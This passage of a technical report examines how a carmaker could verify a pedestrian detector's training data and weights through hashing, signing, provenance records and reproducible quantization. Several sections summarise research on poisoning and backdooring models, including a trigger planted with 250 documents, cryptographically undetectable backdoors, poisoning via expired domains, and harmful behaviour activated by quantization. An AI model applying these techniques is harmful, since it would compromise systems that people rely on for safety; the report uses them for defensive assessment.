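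| Problem | File hash | Signature | Provenance record | Attested or repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images | Missed | Traceable to the contractor, if it signed its delivery | Traceable to every model trained on them | Traceable; a repeat copies the fault |
| Data poisoned before collection | Missed | Traceable to the supplier, if it signed its delivery | Traceable to every model trained on them | Traceable; a repeat copies the fault |
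| Insider alters data before the baseline | Missed, unless someone hashed the data at collection | Missed; the signature covers the altered data | Detected if earlier steps have records; otherwise traceable | Traceable; a repeat copies the fault |
| Compromised training server | Missed | Missed; the bad weights get a valid signature | Traceable to models from that server | Detected, if the repeat runs on independent machines |
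| Swapped file on a hub | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Detected; the repeat gives a different file |
| Tampered update | Missed if the digest arrives with the update | Prevented | Detected if someone compares the car's file with the record | Detected by the same comparison |
| Old version replayed | Prevented if the digest is for the current version | Missed; the old signature is still valid | Detected if someone checks the date | Missed; the old training run was genuine |

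Signatures are good at detecting changes that outsiders make to a file after signing, which is the main protection their supporters promise. They are worse than a plain hash at detecting that an old version has been substituted, because the old version's signature is still valid, whereas a hash matches only one file. Provenance records help with a compromised server only if the attacker didn't alter them. None of these checks detects mislabelling, which is probably the most common problem in the table.

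### How few documents a backdoor needs

The less poisoned data an attack needs, the less likely anyone is to notice it. Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model is an unrealistic amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

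The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Most of these documents began with ordinary text, and all contained a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

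The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

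Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

A signed manifest of such a dataset would list all 250 poisoned documents with correct digests, and inspecting a sample would probably not expose them. If 250 poisoned images were also enough to compromise the pedestrian detector, they would make up 0.0125% of the 2 million images, and a random check of 1,000 images would have about an 88% chance of containing none.

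The figure of 250 may not apply to a detector, since these experiments used only language models. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to plant, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add later. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

If the data look clean, the carmaker could try examining the finished weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models this cannot reveal a backdoor. In the paper's scenario, a client pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in feasible (polynomial)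 time can tell this model from an honestly trained one.

Their first construction works on any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures require the same assumption. The company adds a signature check to the model that treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently, so testing it on images would not reveal the change. Someone who studied the network's structure might still notice the signature check.

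The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler networks. One type has a single hidden layer and computes:

```
answer(x) = sign of the sum over i of  w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))
```

An honest trainer draws the values *g* and *b* at random and trains only the weights *w*. A dishonest trainer draws *g* and *b* from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret key. Adding the key to the input *x* shifts each expression inside the inner brackets by about one half plus a whole number. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. An examiner could tell the two distributions apart only by solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same belief, so a carmaker that trusts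 post-quantum signatures has little reason to dismiss the theorem.

This matters for proofs of training because the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in the random numbers. A proof that didn't cover those numbers would still be valid, and repeating the training exactly from the recorded starting weights would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the randomness, or that several parties generate it together. The carmaker could choose the random seed and require its supplier to expand it with a standard generator, as long as it did this before training began. This works if the supplier provides only computing power. The problem is much harder if the supplier also helps design the model, and the paper leaves that case open.

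It is unclear how much of this applies to a real detector. Developers normally then train all the layers, and the paper calls its construction a proof of concept partly because nobody knew whether the hidden backdoor would survive that training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also notes the lack of any test on a real architecture. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the key to the cosine backdoor gives its holder no real advantage, because people without it can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

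Bogdanov and colleagues built a stronger backdoor for deep networks that no one could reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power. It lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output. But it works only if the first layer consists of random values that training never changes and the later layers roughly preserve distances. An ordinary pedestrian detector would not meet these conditions.

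Defenders may have a better chance against attackers who can only add poisoned examples to the training data, as a dishonest labelling contractor might. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn the trigger from labelled examples during training, a defender with as many examples can learn it the same way. Experiments on four language models supported this. The defender needs access to the weights and a supply of inputs that set off the backdoor, and those inputs may not be available until something has gone wrong. The result also does not cover Goldwasser's attack, which works through the random numbers instead of the labels.

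The carmaker therefore has good reason not to accept "we examined the weights and found nothing" as proof that the pedestrian detector has no backdoor, although none of this shows that a supplier could hide an undetectable one in it.

### Tracing and withdrawal after an incident

Supporters of signing can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the records are useful after an incident. Suppose a car running PD-4.1 fails to brake for a pedestrian. An investigator computes the digest of the weights in the car and finds that it matches the signed record of the tested version. Unless an attacker also had the signing key, the investigator can largely rule out a tampered update or the wrong file, and focus on the data, the training and the design. CoSAI makes this argument when it calls signing a foundation for root-cause analysis.

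If the cause turns out to be the contractor's March delivery of labels, the carmaker can search its provenance records for other detectors trained on those labels, including one that another team trained for a van. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* treats a compromised dependency as out of scope, but suggests using the recorded dependencies for this kind of forensic analysis. Those records need not be complete, so a model's absence from the results would not prove that it was unaffected.

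The carmaker can then block the affected digests, identify the cars that have those files and stop accepting the contractor's signature. But it cannot remove the bad labels' influence from the existing weights. As *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes, nobody can check weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state, so the carmaker has to retrain the detectors, as it did to produce PD-4.1. Good records would not have prevented the pedestrian's accident, though they may prevent another.

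Some of these steps need no preparation. After an accident, the carmaker can still hash the file in each car and block a digest. But it can show that a car has the version the engineers tested only if someone recorded that version's digest at the time of the test. It also needs training records that identified the dataset to trace a dataset to its models, and a signature from the day of delivery to tie a delivery to the contractor. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends putting dataset hashes in an append-only log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the history later.

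The carmaker must also keep the data. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model. The defender loses this advantage by keeping only a digest, or a list of web addresses whose content has since changed.

### Whether a valid signature breeds false confidence

Sceptics also worry that people who see a valid signature will stop looking for other problems. An incident in ordinary software gives this some support. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, an open-source software project. SLSA (2026) explains that they used a proposed code change to run their own program in TanStack's build system. That program left poisoned files in a cache, the release job later loaded them, and the attackers' code stole the job's login token from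 memory. The attackers then used the token to publish the packages with valid attestations.

Several reports described the attestations in the TanStack attack as SLSA Level 3, but the build system did not meet that level's isolation requirements. According to SLSA, a build system that met them would have blocked the attack. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. The project concluded that a signed artifact is not necessarily trustworthy.

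Another warning sign was that the release jobs published packages even though they ended in failure. An alert for that could have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack heard about it from outside researchers, InfoQ (2026) reported.

The incident is good evidence that people misread attestations, but weaker evidence that attestations make them careless, since none of these accounts shows that anyone skipped another check because the signature was valid. Thieves with a working token could probably have published malicious packages even if TanStack had never used attestations, and investigators would at least have known where to look from the accurate record of the release process.

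A release form with a single box marked "model verified" could mislead the carmaker. An engineer might tick the box after checking the signature, and a manager might take it to mean that someone had reviewed the detector's safety. Whatever weight the signature deserves in the safety argument, the form should state what the engineer found: "The file in the car has the same digest as the file in the test report." The review of the labels needs a separate entry with a different person's name.

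## Can a training dataset that keeps changing be pinned to a hash?

Training data seldom stops changing, unlike model weights, which are fixed at release and so can have the same digest in the car as they had in testing. In the data flywheel that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, cars keep sending back scenes that their models got wrong, and by early 2026 Tesla's version had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. In datasets built from web crawls, the pictures at the listed addresses can also change or vanish.

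Tying each hash to one version of the dataset resolves most of the apparent conflict between engineers who want a frozen baseline and engineers who want fresh data. The carmaker can collect new images every day while the version behind PD-5.0 stays unchanged. The harder cases are images that the carmaker never held and images that it has to delete.

### Snapshots and what they cost

A snapshot is a signed record of everything in the dataset at one moment. Suppose the carmaker adds 10,000 images from its cars to the 2 million behind PD-5.0 and calls the result PD-5.1. The record could be very short:

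```
training images      2,010,000 files      root 71d2...
labels               2,010,000 records    root c90e...
drives per split     3 lists              root 4ab6...
previous images      PD-5.0               root 5be0...
```

Each root is the top of a Merkle tree, so one signature on these four lines covers every image, label and split. Because the roots are separate, a reviewer can see that a correction changed the labels but not the images. If the carmaker stores each image under its own digest, it doesn't need a second copy of the old images, and PD-5.1 adds 5 GB of new images and a 64 MB list of digests.

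*ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents photographs of dog waste for training detectors, argues that content addresses make it hard to alter a dataset silently, and encourages researchers to cite the digests in their papers. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposes putting a model and its datasets in a single manifest. When several detectors share a dataset, it seems simpler for each model's manifest to quote the dataset's roots.

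The first full hash takes the longest. Gan and Ghodsi list GPT2-XL at 8.6 GB, and their slowest processor run hashed it in 26 seconds, or about 330 MB a second. At that speed the carmaker's terabyte takes about 50 minutes, slightly less than the earlier estimate based on the number of weights. Adding 10,000 images takes about 15 seconds, plus roughly 10,000 very small hashes to extend the tree. Rebuilding the whole tree from the stored digests would take about a second. A membership proof is still 21 digests, or 672 bytes, and grows to 704 bytes when the dataset passes 2,097,152 images.

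The 15-second update reuses the old digests without rereading the old images, so it would miss any that a failing disk had since damaged. The carmaker should therefore run the quick update with each delivery and the full one before each training run.

The carmaker also has to assign new images to splits. To keep each drive within one split, it could hash the drive's number, divide the result by 100 and use the remainder to choose the split. Later additions then cannot move an old drive from the test set to the training set. When the carmaker adds new test images, it should also keep a separate list of the old ones. Otherwise a lower miss rate might only mean that the test had become easier.

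### Hashing by addition

Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) deals with a faster-changing collection, a configuration database copied to many machines. The central machine signs a digest after every update, and rereading the whole database each time would be far too slow. With a Merkle tree, updates are quick only for machines that keep the entire tree in memory. Facebook instead used LtHash, a lattice hash, which takes its name from the mathematical problem behind its security:

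```
LtHash({M1, ..., Mk}) = h(M1) + ... + h(Mk)   (mod 2^16)
```

Here *h* turns each entry into 1,024 numbers of 16 bits, or 2 KB. The computer adds the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and so on, discarding anything carried beyond 16 bits. If two sets *S* and *T* have no entries in common, it follows that:

```
LtHash(S ∪ T) = LtHash(S) + LtHash(T)
new total     = old total − h(old entry) + h(new entry)
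```

Subtracting an image's hash from the total removes that image from the dataset's hash. In a simplified version, each hash is two numbers, added modulo 100. If image A hashes to (61, 7) and image B to (52, 90), the total is (13, 97). Subtracting B gives (−39, 7), which equals (61, 7), the hash of A alone. Removing an image takes the same work whether the dataset has two images or 2 billion. Each entry should include a unique number, because the sum ignores order and, with a modulus of 65,536, that many identical entries would cancel to zero.

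A lattice hash gives no short proof of membership, because anyone can subtract the hash of any image from the total and present the remainder as the hash of the other images. The sum also has to be long, because an attacker can search through combinations of many entries at once, in what is called a generalised birthday attack. Gan and Ghodsi use only 64 bytes, which looks unwise. By a standard estimate, an attacker free to choose about 33,000 entries could reach any desired 64-byte total in roughly 2^47 operations, which a rented cluster could perform.

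The Merkle tree is the better choice for the carmaker because a lattice hash would save only about a second per delivery. Lattice hashing makes more sense for a collection that changes every few seconds.

### Which versioning tools resist deliberate collisions

Engineers rarely build these records by hand. The usual tools all give each version of a dataset an identifier, but the identifiers differ in how strongly they guarantee that its bytes haven't changed.

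| Tool | What identifies a version | Hash of the data | Resists deliberate collisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git LFS | A Git commit with a small pointer file for each large file | SHA-256 | Yes for the files; many repositories still use SHA-1 for the commit |
| DVC | A Git commit with text files that hold digests | Usually MD5 | No |
| lakeFS | A commit ID for the whole repository | Depends on what the ID covers | Confirm for the installed version |
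| Iceberg tables | A snapshot number that leads to lists of data files | Lists traditionally give path and size, without a digest | No; needs a separate manifest |
| Hugging Face (Xet) | A Git commit with pointer files, above chunk storage | SHA-256 for files, BLAKE3 for chunks | Yes for files and chunks |

The runway sign classifier team used DVC. According to its documentation, DVC uses MD5 for local files and, for some files in cloud storage, an ETag, which is a version label supplied by the server. MD5 still detects accidental changes, but collisions are easy to produce, so a dishonest labelling contractor could prepare a clean picture and a doctored one with the same digest, then swap in the doctored one after the review. A developer note for Dune, a build tool, also warns that people can create collisions deliberately, especially with MD5.

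The carmaker can keep DVC for storage and sign a separate list of SHA-256 digests. Xvc, a similar tool, supports several hash functions and identifies the one it used with a code in each stored file's path, which would make it easier to replace a broken function.

lakeFS (2025) took over the DVC project in November 2025. The company's own product versions whole stores of data much as Git versions code, and Katz (2026) reports that it can now also serve as a catalogue for Iceberg, a format that keeps one large table in many files. A snapshot number is handy for finding last month's table. It gives no protection if someone with write access overwrites a data file with another of the same size.

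Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, is designed for large files that change a little at a time. It computes a rolling hash along each file and cuts the file into chunks wherever the nearby bytes produce a certain pattern. If someone inserts one image near the start of a 10 GB archive, most cuts still fall between the same bytes, so most chunks keep their digests. With blocks of fixed size, the insertion would shift every later block and change its digest. The IETF's *XET* (2026), a draft specification, makes BLAKE3 the default function for hashing chunks. According to *Hashing*, another description of the protocol, Xet groups the chunks and identifies each group by a Merkle root.

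BLAKE3 has no known practical collisions, but it is not on NIST's list of approved hash functions. An assessor who requires an approved function can use the file's SHA-256 digest, which must be included in the pointer file according to Hugging Face's *xet documentation*.

### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

The university laboratory that supplied the base model for PD-5.0 may have trained it on a public list of image URLs and captions. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the owner of a URL can replace or remove the image after someone has listed the URL.

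*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could exploit this. The researchers searched ten such datasets for expired domain names that were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. The researchers bought six domains per dataset, logged the requests and, over six months, counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025%, and trained a model that misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

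Their remedy, a SHA-256 digest for each listed image, stops the attack but also makes downloaders discard many good images. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files for Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same digest as the original file.

The other 1.8 million had changed, often harmlessly. A website that resizes a photograph or saves it at a different quality rewrites the file, so the digest changes even though the picture looks the same. A perceptual hash would tolerate this because it gives similar values for pictures that look alike. But Carlini and colleagues rejected it as a defence because an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the expected perceptual hash.

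Six of the ten datasets now come with SHA-256 digests, and the most popular download program can check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had none. LAION (2024), the organisation behind several of the lists, describes its stored digests as MD5 and SHA-1, so users should check which type their copy contains. LAION computed them in early 2023 for a list assembled in 2022, so if an attacker had replaced an image in between, the digest would match the replacement.

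Checking digests also cannot bring back missing images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that in a crawl of the DataComp list up to April 2026, 76.1% of the addresses tried still returned a file but only 39.6% gave a usable image, mostly because many images were too small. The losses are not quite random. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found slightly more faces among the images that failed to download, which could matter to a team that wants pictures of people. *Theia* (2026) replaces each missing image with one from another address on the list until it has exactly 100,000 images. Two teams that do this a year apart will get different datasets of the same size.

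The dependable solution is to store the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, which is easier for a collection in the public domain. It replaces any image it has to withdraw with a similar one, but each replacement creates a new version that needs a new root hash.

Even a complete archive can preserve bad data. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited pages just before they were copied could get bad text into 6.5% of the English articles. The published copy would keep that text even if an editor removed it from the site an hour later. The researchers suggest waiting before finalising a copy, so that moderators have time to catch bad edits. The carmaker could likewise hold new images for review before adding them to a baseline.

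### Checking images during training

Training programs usually shuffle the images on every pass and crop, flip or brighten them, so the program has to check each image before altering it. The carmaker's 64 MB list of digests fits easily in memory, so the program can hash each image as it loads, in any order, and reject any that does not match.

A lattice hash also tolerates shuffling, since the total at the end of a pass is the same in any order. But a wrong total shows up only after the network has trained on the altered image, and it does not identify which image was altered. Checking each image separately is better for a safety-related model.

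*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sensibly recommends that engineers who permanently keep a cropped or flipped image store it as a new entry and document the change. For temporary crops, the carmaker can rely on the code, settings and random seeds in its baseline.

The guidance supports much of the configuration view. It recommends signing the original data, having whoever makes each revision sign it, and keeping an append-only signed database of changes. It also recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which looks more urgent after the announcements of December 2026. When a training run opens the database, the system should check the database's certificate, and stop the run and start an audit if the check fails. This is advice, mainly for defence contractors, government agencies and operators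 of critical infrastructure, so it doesn't bind the carmaker.

A certificate check confirms only whose database it is, so the carmaker should also recompute the roots. The NSA expects an append-only record to help ensure that no single party can alter data undetected, but this works only if someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest root. Otherwise, a company that controls both the record and the signing key could rebuild the whole history.

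For lists of web addresses, the guidance adopts Carlini's hash check. It acknowledges that raw web crawls have no trusted original to hash, and suggests trusting an image and caption only if they appear together on many sites. It advises organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot vet it.

### Deleting images from a baseline

The guidance favours an append-only database "where feasible" but allows for the possibility that some material may have to be deleted. A carmaker with cameras on public roads will almost certainly have to delete some. Suppose a woman recognises herself in a published sample and asks the carmaker to erase the picture. The picture is in the baseline for PD-5.0, which is running in cars.

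If a carmaker has to delete a picture from a dataset hashed in a Merkle tree, it can keep the picture's 32-byte digest in the tree, so the old root remains valid and an auditor can still confirm any of the other images. The leftover digest would let anyone with a copy of the picture confirm that it had been in the dataset. To prevent this, the carmaker could hash each image with a different secret random number from the start, and delete the number along with the image. A data-protection authority would still have to accept that the remaining digest is no longer personal data.

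Deleting images doesn't change the trained weights, but it makes an exact repeat of the training impossible, because that requires every image. An independent laboratory would therefore have to repeat the training before the first deletion. Losing a few of the 2 million images makes little difference overall, but very few of them show wheelchair users. If twenty of those had to be deleted, the next version might no longer meet its data requirements, and the engineers would need to check.

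LAION has shown how deletion can work on a much larger scale. After a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in its list of more than 5 billion addresses, LAION compared its stored digests with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open the pictures. Owners of older copies can compare them with the new list and delete any entries it lacks. This comparison doesn't expose the illegal links, because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time.

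LAION computed the digests to stop poisoning, but they were also useful for cleaning the dataset. They match only exact copies, however, so a resized version of a known image could remain in the list. Hugging Face has since blocked at least one copy of the original dataset, and its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs users to the cleaned version. A model's records may therefore correctly name a dataset that an investigator can no longer obtain.

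### What a certifier could ask for

A certifier could settle the matter for PD-5.1 by asking the carmaker to carry out four checks:

- Recompute the roots in the training record from the stored images, labels and splits. At 50 minutes for the images, there is no need to settle for a sample.
- List every difference between PD-5.0 and PD-5.1, and match each one to an approved change.
- Produce a deletion record for every digest whose image is gone.
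- Change one pixel in a copy of the dataset and start a training run, which should refuse the altered image.

A carmaker with 10 petabytes of recordings would need almost a year to rehash them on one processor core, or about eight hours on a thousand cores if its storage could keep up. At that scale, the certifier could reasonably ask for membership proofs for images it picks at random, and for a full rehash only of the data used in the released model.

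The laboratory's base model is harder to deal with. If the laboratory kept only a list of web addresses, it would fail the first check, and the carmaker could not fix that by hashing whatever the addresses return today. The carmaker would have to treat the base model's training data as impossible to examine, and either test PD-5.1 with that in mind or start from a different model.

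## Does a signature still hold after quantization and compilation?

The certifier's checks on PD-5.1 go no further than the training data. The carmaker signs the released weights when training ends, but the cars run an 8-bit, compiled file with different bytes. The signature doesn't match that file, even if nobody has tampered with it. The carmaker therefore needs other evidence that the file came from the signed weights and still detects pedestrians.

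### From 32 bits to 8

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose the detector contains these four weights:

```
released weight     0.520    -1.270    0.031    0.884
divided by 0.01     52       -127      3.1      88.4
stored code         52       -127      3        88
multiplied by 0.01  0.520    -1.270    0.030    0.880
```

This converter uses whole numbers from −127 to 127, which fit in 8 bits. It picks a scale of 0.01 so that the largest weight just fits, divides each weight by the scale, and stores the nearest whole number. To use a weight, the car's computer multiplies the stored number by the scale. The four weights took up 16 bytes and now take up 4, plus a scale that many weights can share. The last two weights are slightly different after this process, and nobody can recover the originals from the stored numbers.

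A scale of 0.0101 would also have been legitimate, and would have given the codes 51, −126, 3 and 88. Converters differ in how they choose. Some search for the scale that causes the least rounding error, and some first run the model on sample inputs, called calibration data, to find which weights matter most. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to the result. *QAM-W* (2026) compares several ways of reducing one language model to about 4 bits per weight. The model's perplexity (lower is better) rose by 2.9% with the best method and by 24.6% with plain rounding.

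### Compiling for the car's chip

A compiler turns the network into a program for one type of processor. NVIDIA's TensorRT is a common compiler and has a version for car computers. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, TensorRT picks the fastest available kernel (a small GPU program) for each layer of the network and saves the result as a file called an engine. It also merges some layers. If one layer multiplies its input by 0.5 and the next multiplies by 4, a compiler can store a single multiplication by 2, and neither original number appears in the file.

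By default, NVIDIA guarantees compatibility only between an engine and the operating system, processor type, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it. If the carmaker uses two generations of chip in its cars, it needs at least two engines for one released model, each with its own digest.

An obvious check is re-derivation, or repeating the conversion from its recorded inputs and comparing the results bit for bit. This will often fail with TensorRT's default settings, because the builder times several kernels for each layer, and when two are almost equally fast, background GPU noise can decide which one it picks. Different kernels add numbers in different orders and so round differently. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* warns that repeated builds typically don't produce engines with bit-identical results.

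Engineers can save the builder's choices in a file called an editable timing cache and force the same choices next time. NVIDIA (2026) describes the same method in its June guide for car computers, but promises only the same kernels, not the same bytes. Before relying on re-derivation, the carmaker should build the engine twice with the cache and compare the digests.

A finished engine is more predictable. NVIDIA says that, apart from two kinds of layer, the same input in the same environment gives the same output. However, an image's result can change with its position in a batch or with the other images in it. Results from a test bench that processes 32 images at a time may therefore not exactly match those from a camera that processes one at a time.

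These differences are usually tiny, but they can matter when a detector turns its scores into decisions. In release notes for its car computers, NVIDIA (2026) reports that in some object detectors, small numerical differences between candidates with close scores can change which detections the model selects. The company adds that the highest-confidence detections remain accurate. But a detector could easily give a low score to a child half hidden behind a van, so that accuracy may not help the child.

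### What 198 popular repositories disclosed

Ordinary software has a well-developed answer to this problem, reproducible builds. Independent people compile the same source code and check that they get the same bytes, so users don't have to trust whoever compiled the copy they downloaded. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, pass such a test. In October 2026 they published a study of whether quantized language models can be reproduced in the same way.

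They looked at GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. They write the conversion as:

```
Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)
```

*Q* is the converted file and *T* the conversion. An outsider who wants to repeat it needs to know five things:

- *W*, the full-precision weights.
- *θ*, the recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor, or block of related weights.
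- *C*, the calibration file, if the converter used one.
- *M*, the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.
- *E*, the environment: the converter's version, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They read the header of one file from each, preferably a file in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit type. To pass, a repository had to make the source weights and any calibration file available, and record the converter's version and something about the environment.

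None of the 198 repositories passed. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no standard field for the converter's version or its environment. Publishers could have given these details in their model cards, the descriptions that accompany models, so the researchers searched all 198 cards. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting that turned out to matter. The researchers also had AI agents try to refute the verdict for 12 repositories, and the agents failed every time.

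The zero reflects gaps in record-keeping and does not mean that nobody could reproduce the files. In 148 of the repositories, only the version and environment record was missing. That count is generous because it accepts the public weights of the model the publisher named as the base, which are the wrong weights for a fine-tuned model. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file.

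### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight of the files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. All four repositories came from one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the converter release, calibration file and standard preset that the publisher had disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight.

The cards omitted two settings. The first was the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor. For three of the models, a card might say "Q4_K_M" even though the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than that preset normally does. The researchers could copy the correct formats from the published file's header. The second setting was floating-point contraction, which determines how the converter rounds some of its calculations.

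With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers, and five matched on ARM, the type in most phones. The default build on x86 already had the right contraction setting, so supplying the recipe was enough to produce those matches. Two of the failures on ARM came from blocks of zeros that the converter had stored as different bytes with the same numerical value. The remaining file came from an older release that adapts to the processor it is compiled on. The best of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

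A match here means the weights have identical digests. Liu and Tsai left out the metadata because the converter can write a local folder path into it. A carmaker that wanted the digest of the whole file to match would have to keep that path the same in every conversion or remove it.

Seven out of eight is encouraging, but it can't be used as an estimate for the other repositories because the researchers picked a publisher who shares the necessary inputs. They estimate that someone could rebuild at least three of the 198 sampled files by guessing the environment.

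The calibration file was harder to reproduce. The researchers had the sample text behind one of these files, with a matching digest, and ran the named release on it. The new file had the same structure, but none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The values typically differed by only about 5 parts in 100,000, yet using the new file changed 141 of the converted model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself and record its digest, because naming the sample text isn't enough. For the detector, the equivalent would be the scales or statistics that the converter computes from the calibration images.

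### One rounding or two

The contraction setting matters because many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding only at the end. Otherwise, they round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a computer that keeps three significant digits:

```
two roundings:  1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, stored as 5.61
                5.61 − 5.60 = 0.0100
one rounding:   1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 = 0.0088, stored as 0.00880
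```

Real computers keep far more digits, so the difference is much smaller. But llama.cpp's converter compares many scales for each block of weights, and when two are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one it picks. The other scale then produces different codes, as it did for the detector's four weights.

Liu and Tsai converted the same model on an ARM machine and an x86 machine using default builds of the converter, and three of the four formats they tried differed between the machines. Ten repeats with the same build on the same machine always gave identical files. Compiling the converter with `-ffp-contract=off`, which disables floating-point contraction, made all four formats match across the two machines. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for repeatable conversions, had already reported this cause and fix.

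The setting had a negligible effect on quality. Perplexity rose 0.06%, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. The test covered only one model, with 1.5 billion weights, in one format. Even so, the setting looks like an easy choice for anyone who wants repeatable conversions. A proposal to make it the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

In ordinary software, many differences between builds come from dates, folder names and file order, which engineers can standardise without affecting the program. That doesn't work for quantization, because the differences are in the weights.

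### Near matches and spot checks

Accepting a rebuilt file that is almost the same as the published one could let an attacker hide changes to the weights. In one comparison, two untampered builds of a 4-bit file differed in only 0.22% of the weights, and most of those differed very little. But a checker who doesn't know which environment the publisher used must tolerate the differences that any plausible environment could cause. Liu and Tsai estimate that this would let an attacker change almost 0.2% of the weights by one step each, or about 2 million weights in their test model, without standing out.

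Fewer edits could have a much larger effect if someone chose them carefully. The researchers changed the model's numbers for a single word, which made it complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected the change. An exact comparison would have, as it would detect any change to the file.

Another shortcut, like replaying random training steps, is to re-derive only some of the file. If someone has altered a fraction *p* of its blocks, then *k* random checks find at least one altered block with probability:

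```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

For *p* = 0.001, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing, and 0.999^*k* falls to 5% when *k* is about 3,000. So 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detection. If the detector's 25 million weights were in blocks of 256, about 98 of the roughly 98,000 blocks would be altered, and the checker would need to look at only 3% of the file.

For a single altered block, the formula gives about 293,000 required checks, three times the number of blocks, because it allows the checker to draw the same block more than once. Without repeats, the checker would still need to examine 95% of the blocks. Liu and Tsai favour re-deriving the whole file, and there is little reason to do less for a model as small as the detector.

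The argument that an exact comparison exposes any tampering with the conversion depends on a few assumptions. The hash function must resist collisions, at least one person must repeat the conversion honestly, and every honest repeat must give the same bytes in the environments people use. The released weights must also be trustworthy, because an honest conversion can activate harmful behaviour that someone planted in them and that stays hidden at full precision. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this for GGUF files.

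The study covers language models converted by llama.cpp on ordinary processors. It did not test TensorRT, any other compiler for embedded chips, or quantization methods that run on GPUs. The most useful part for the carmaker is probably the list of things to record, because recording them during the conversion is much easier than reconstructing them a year later.

### Trained and inference models

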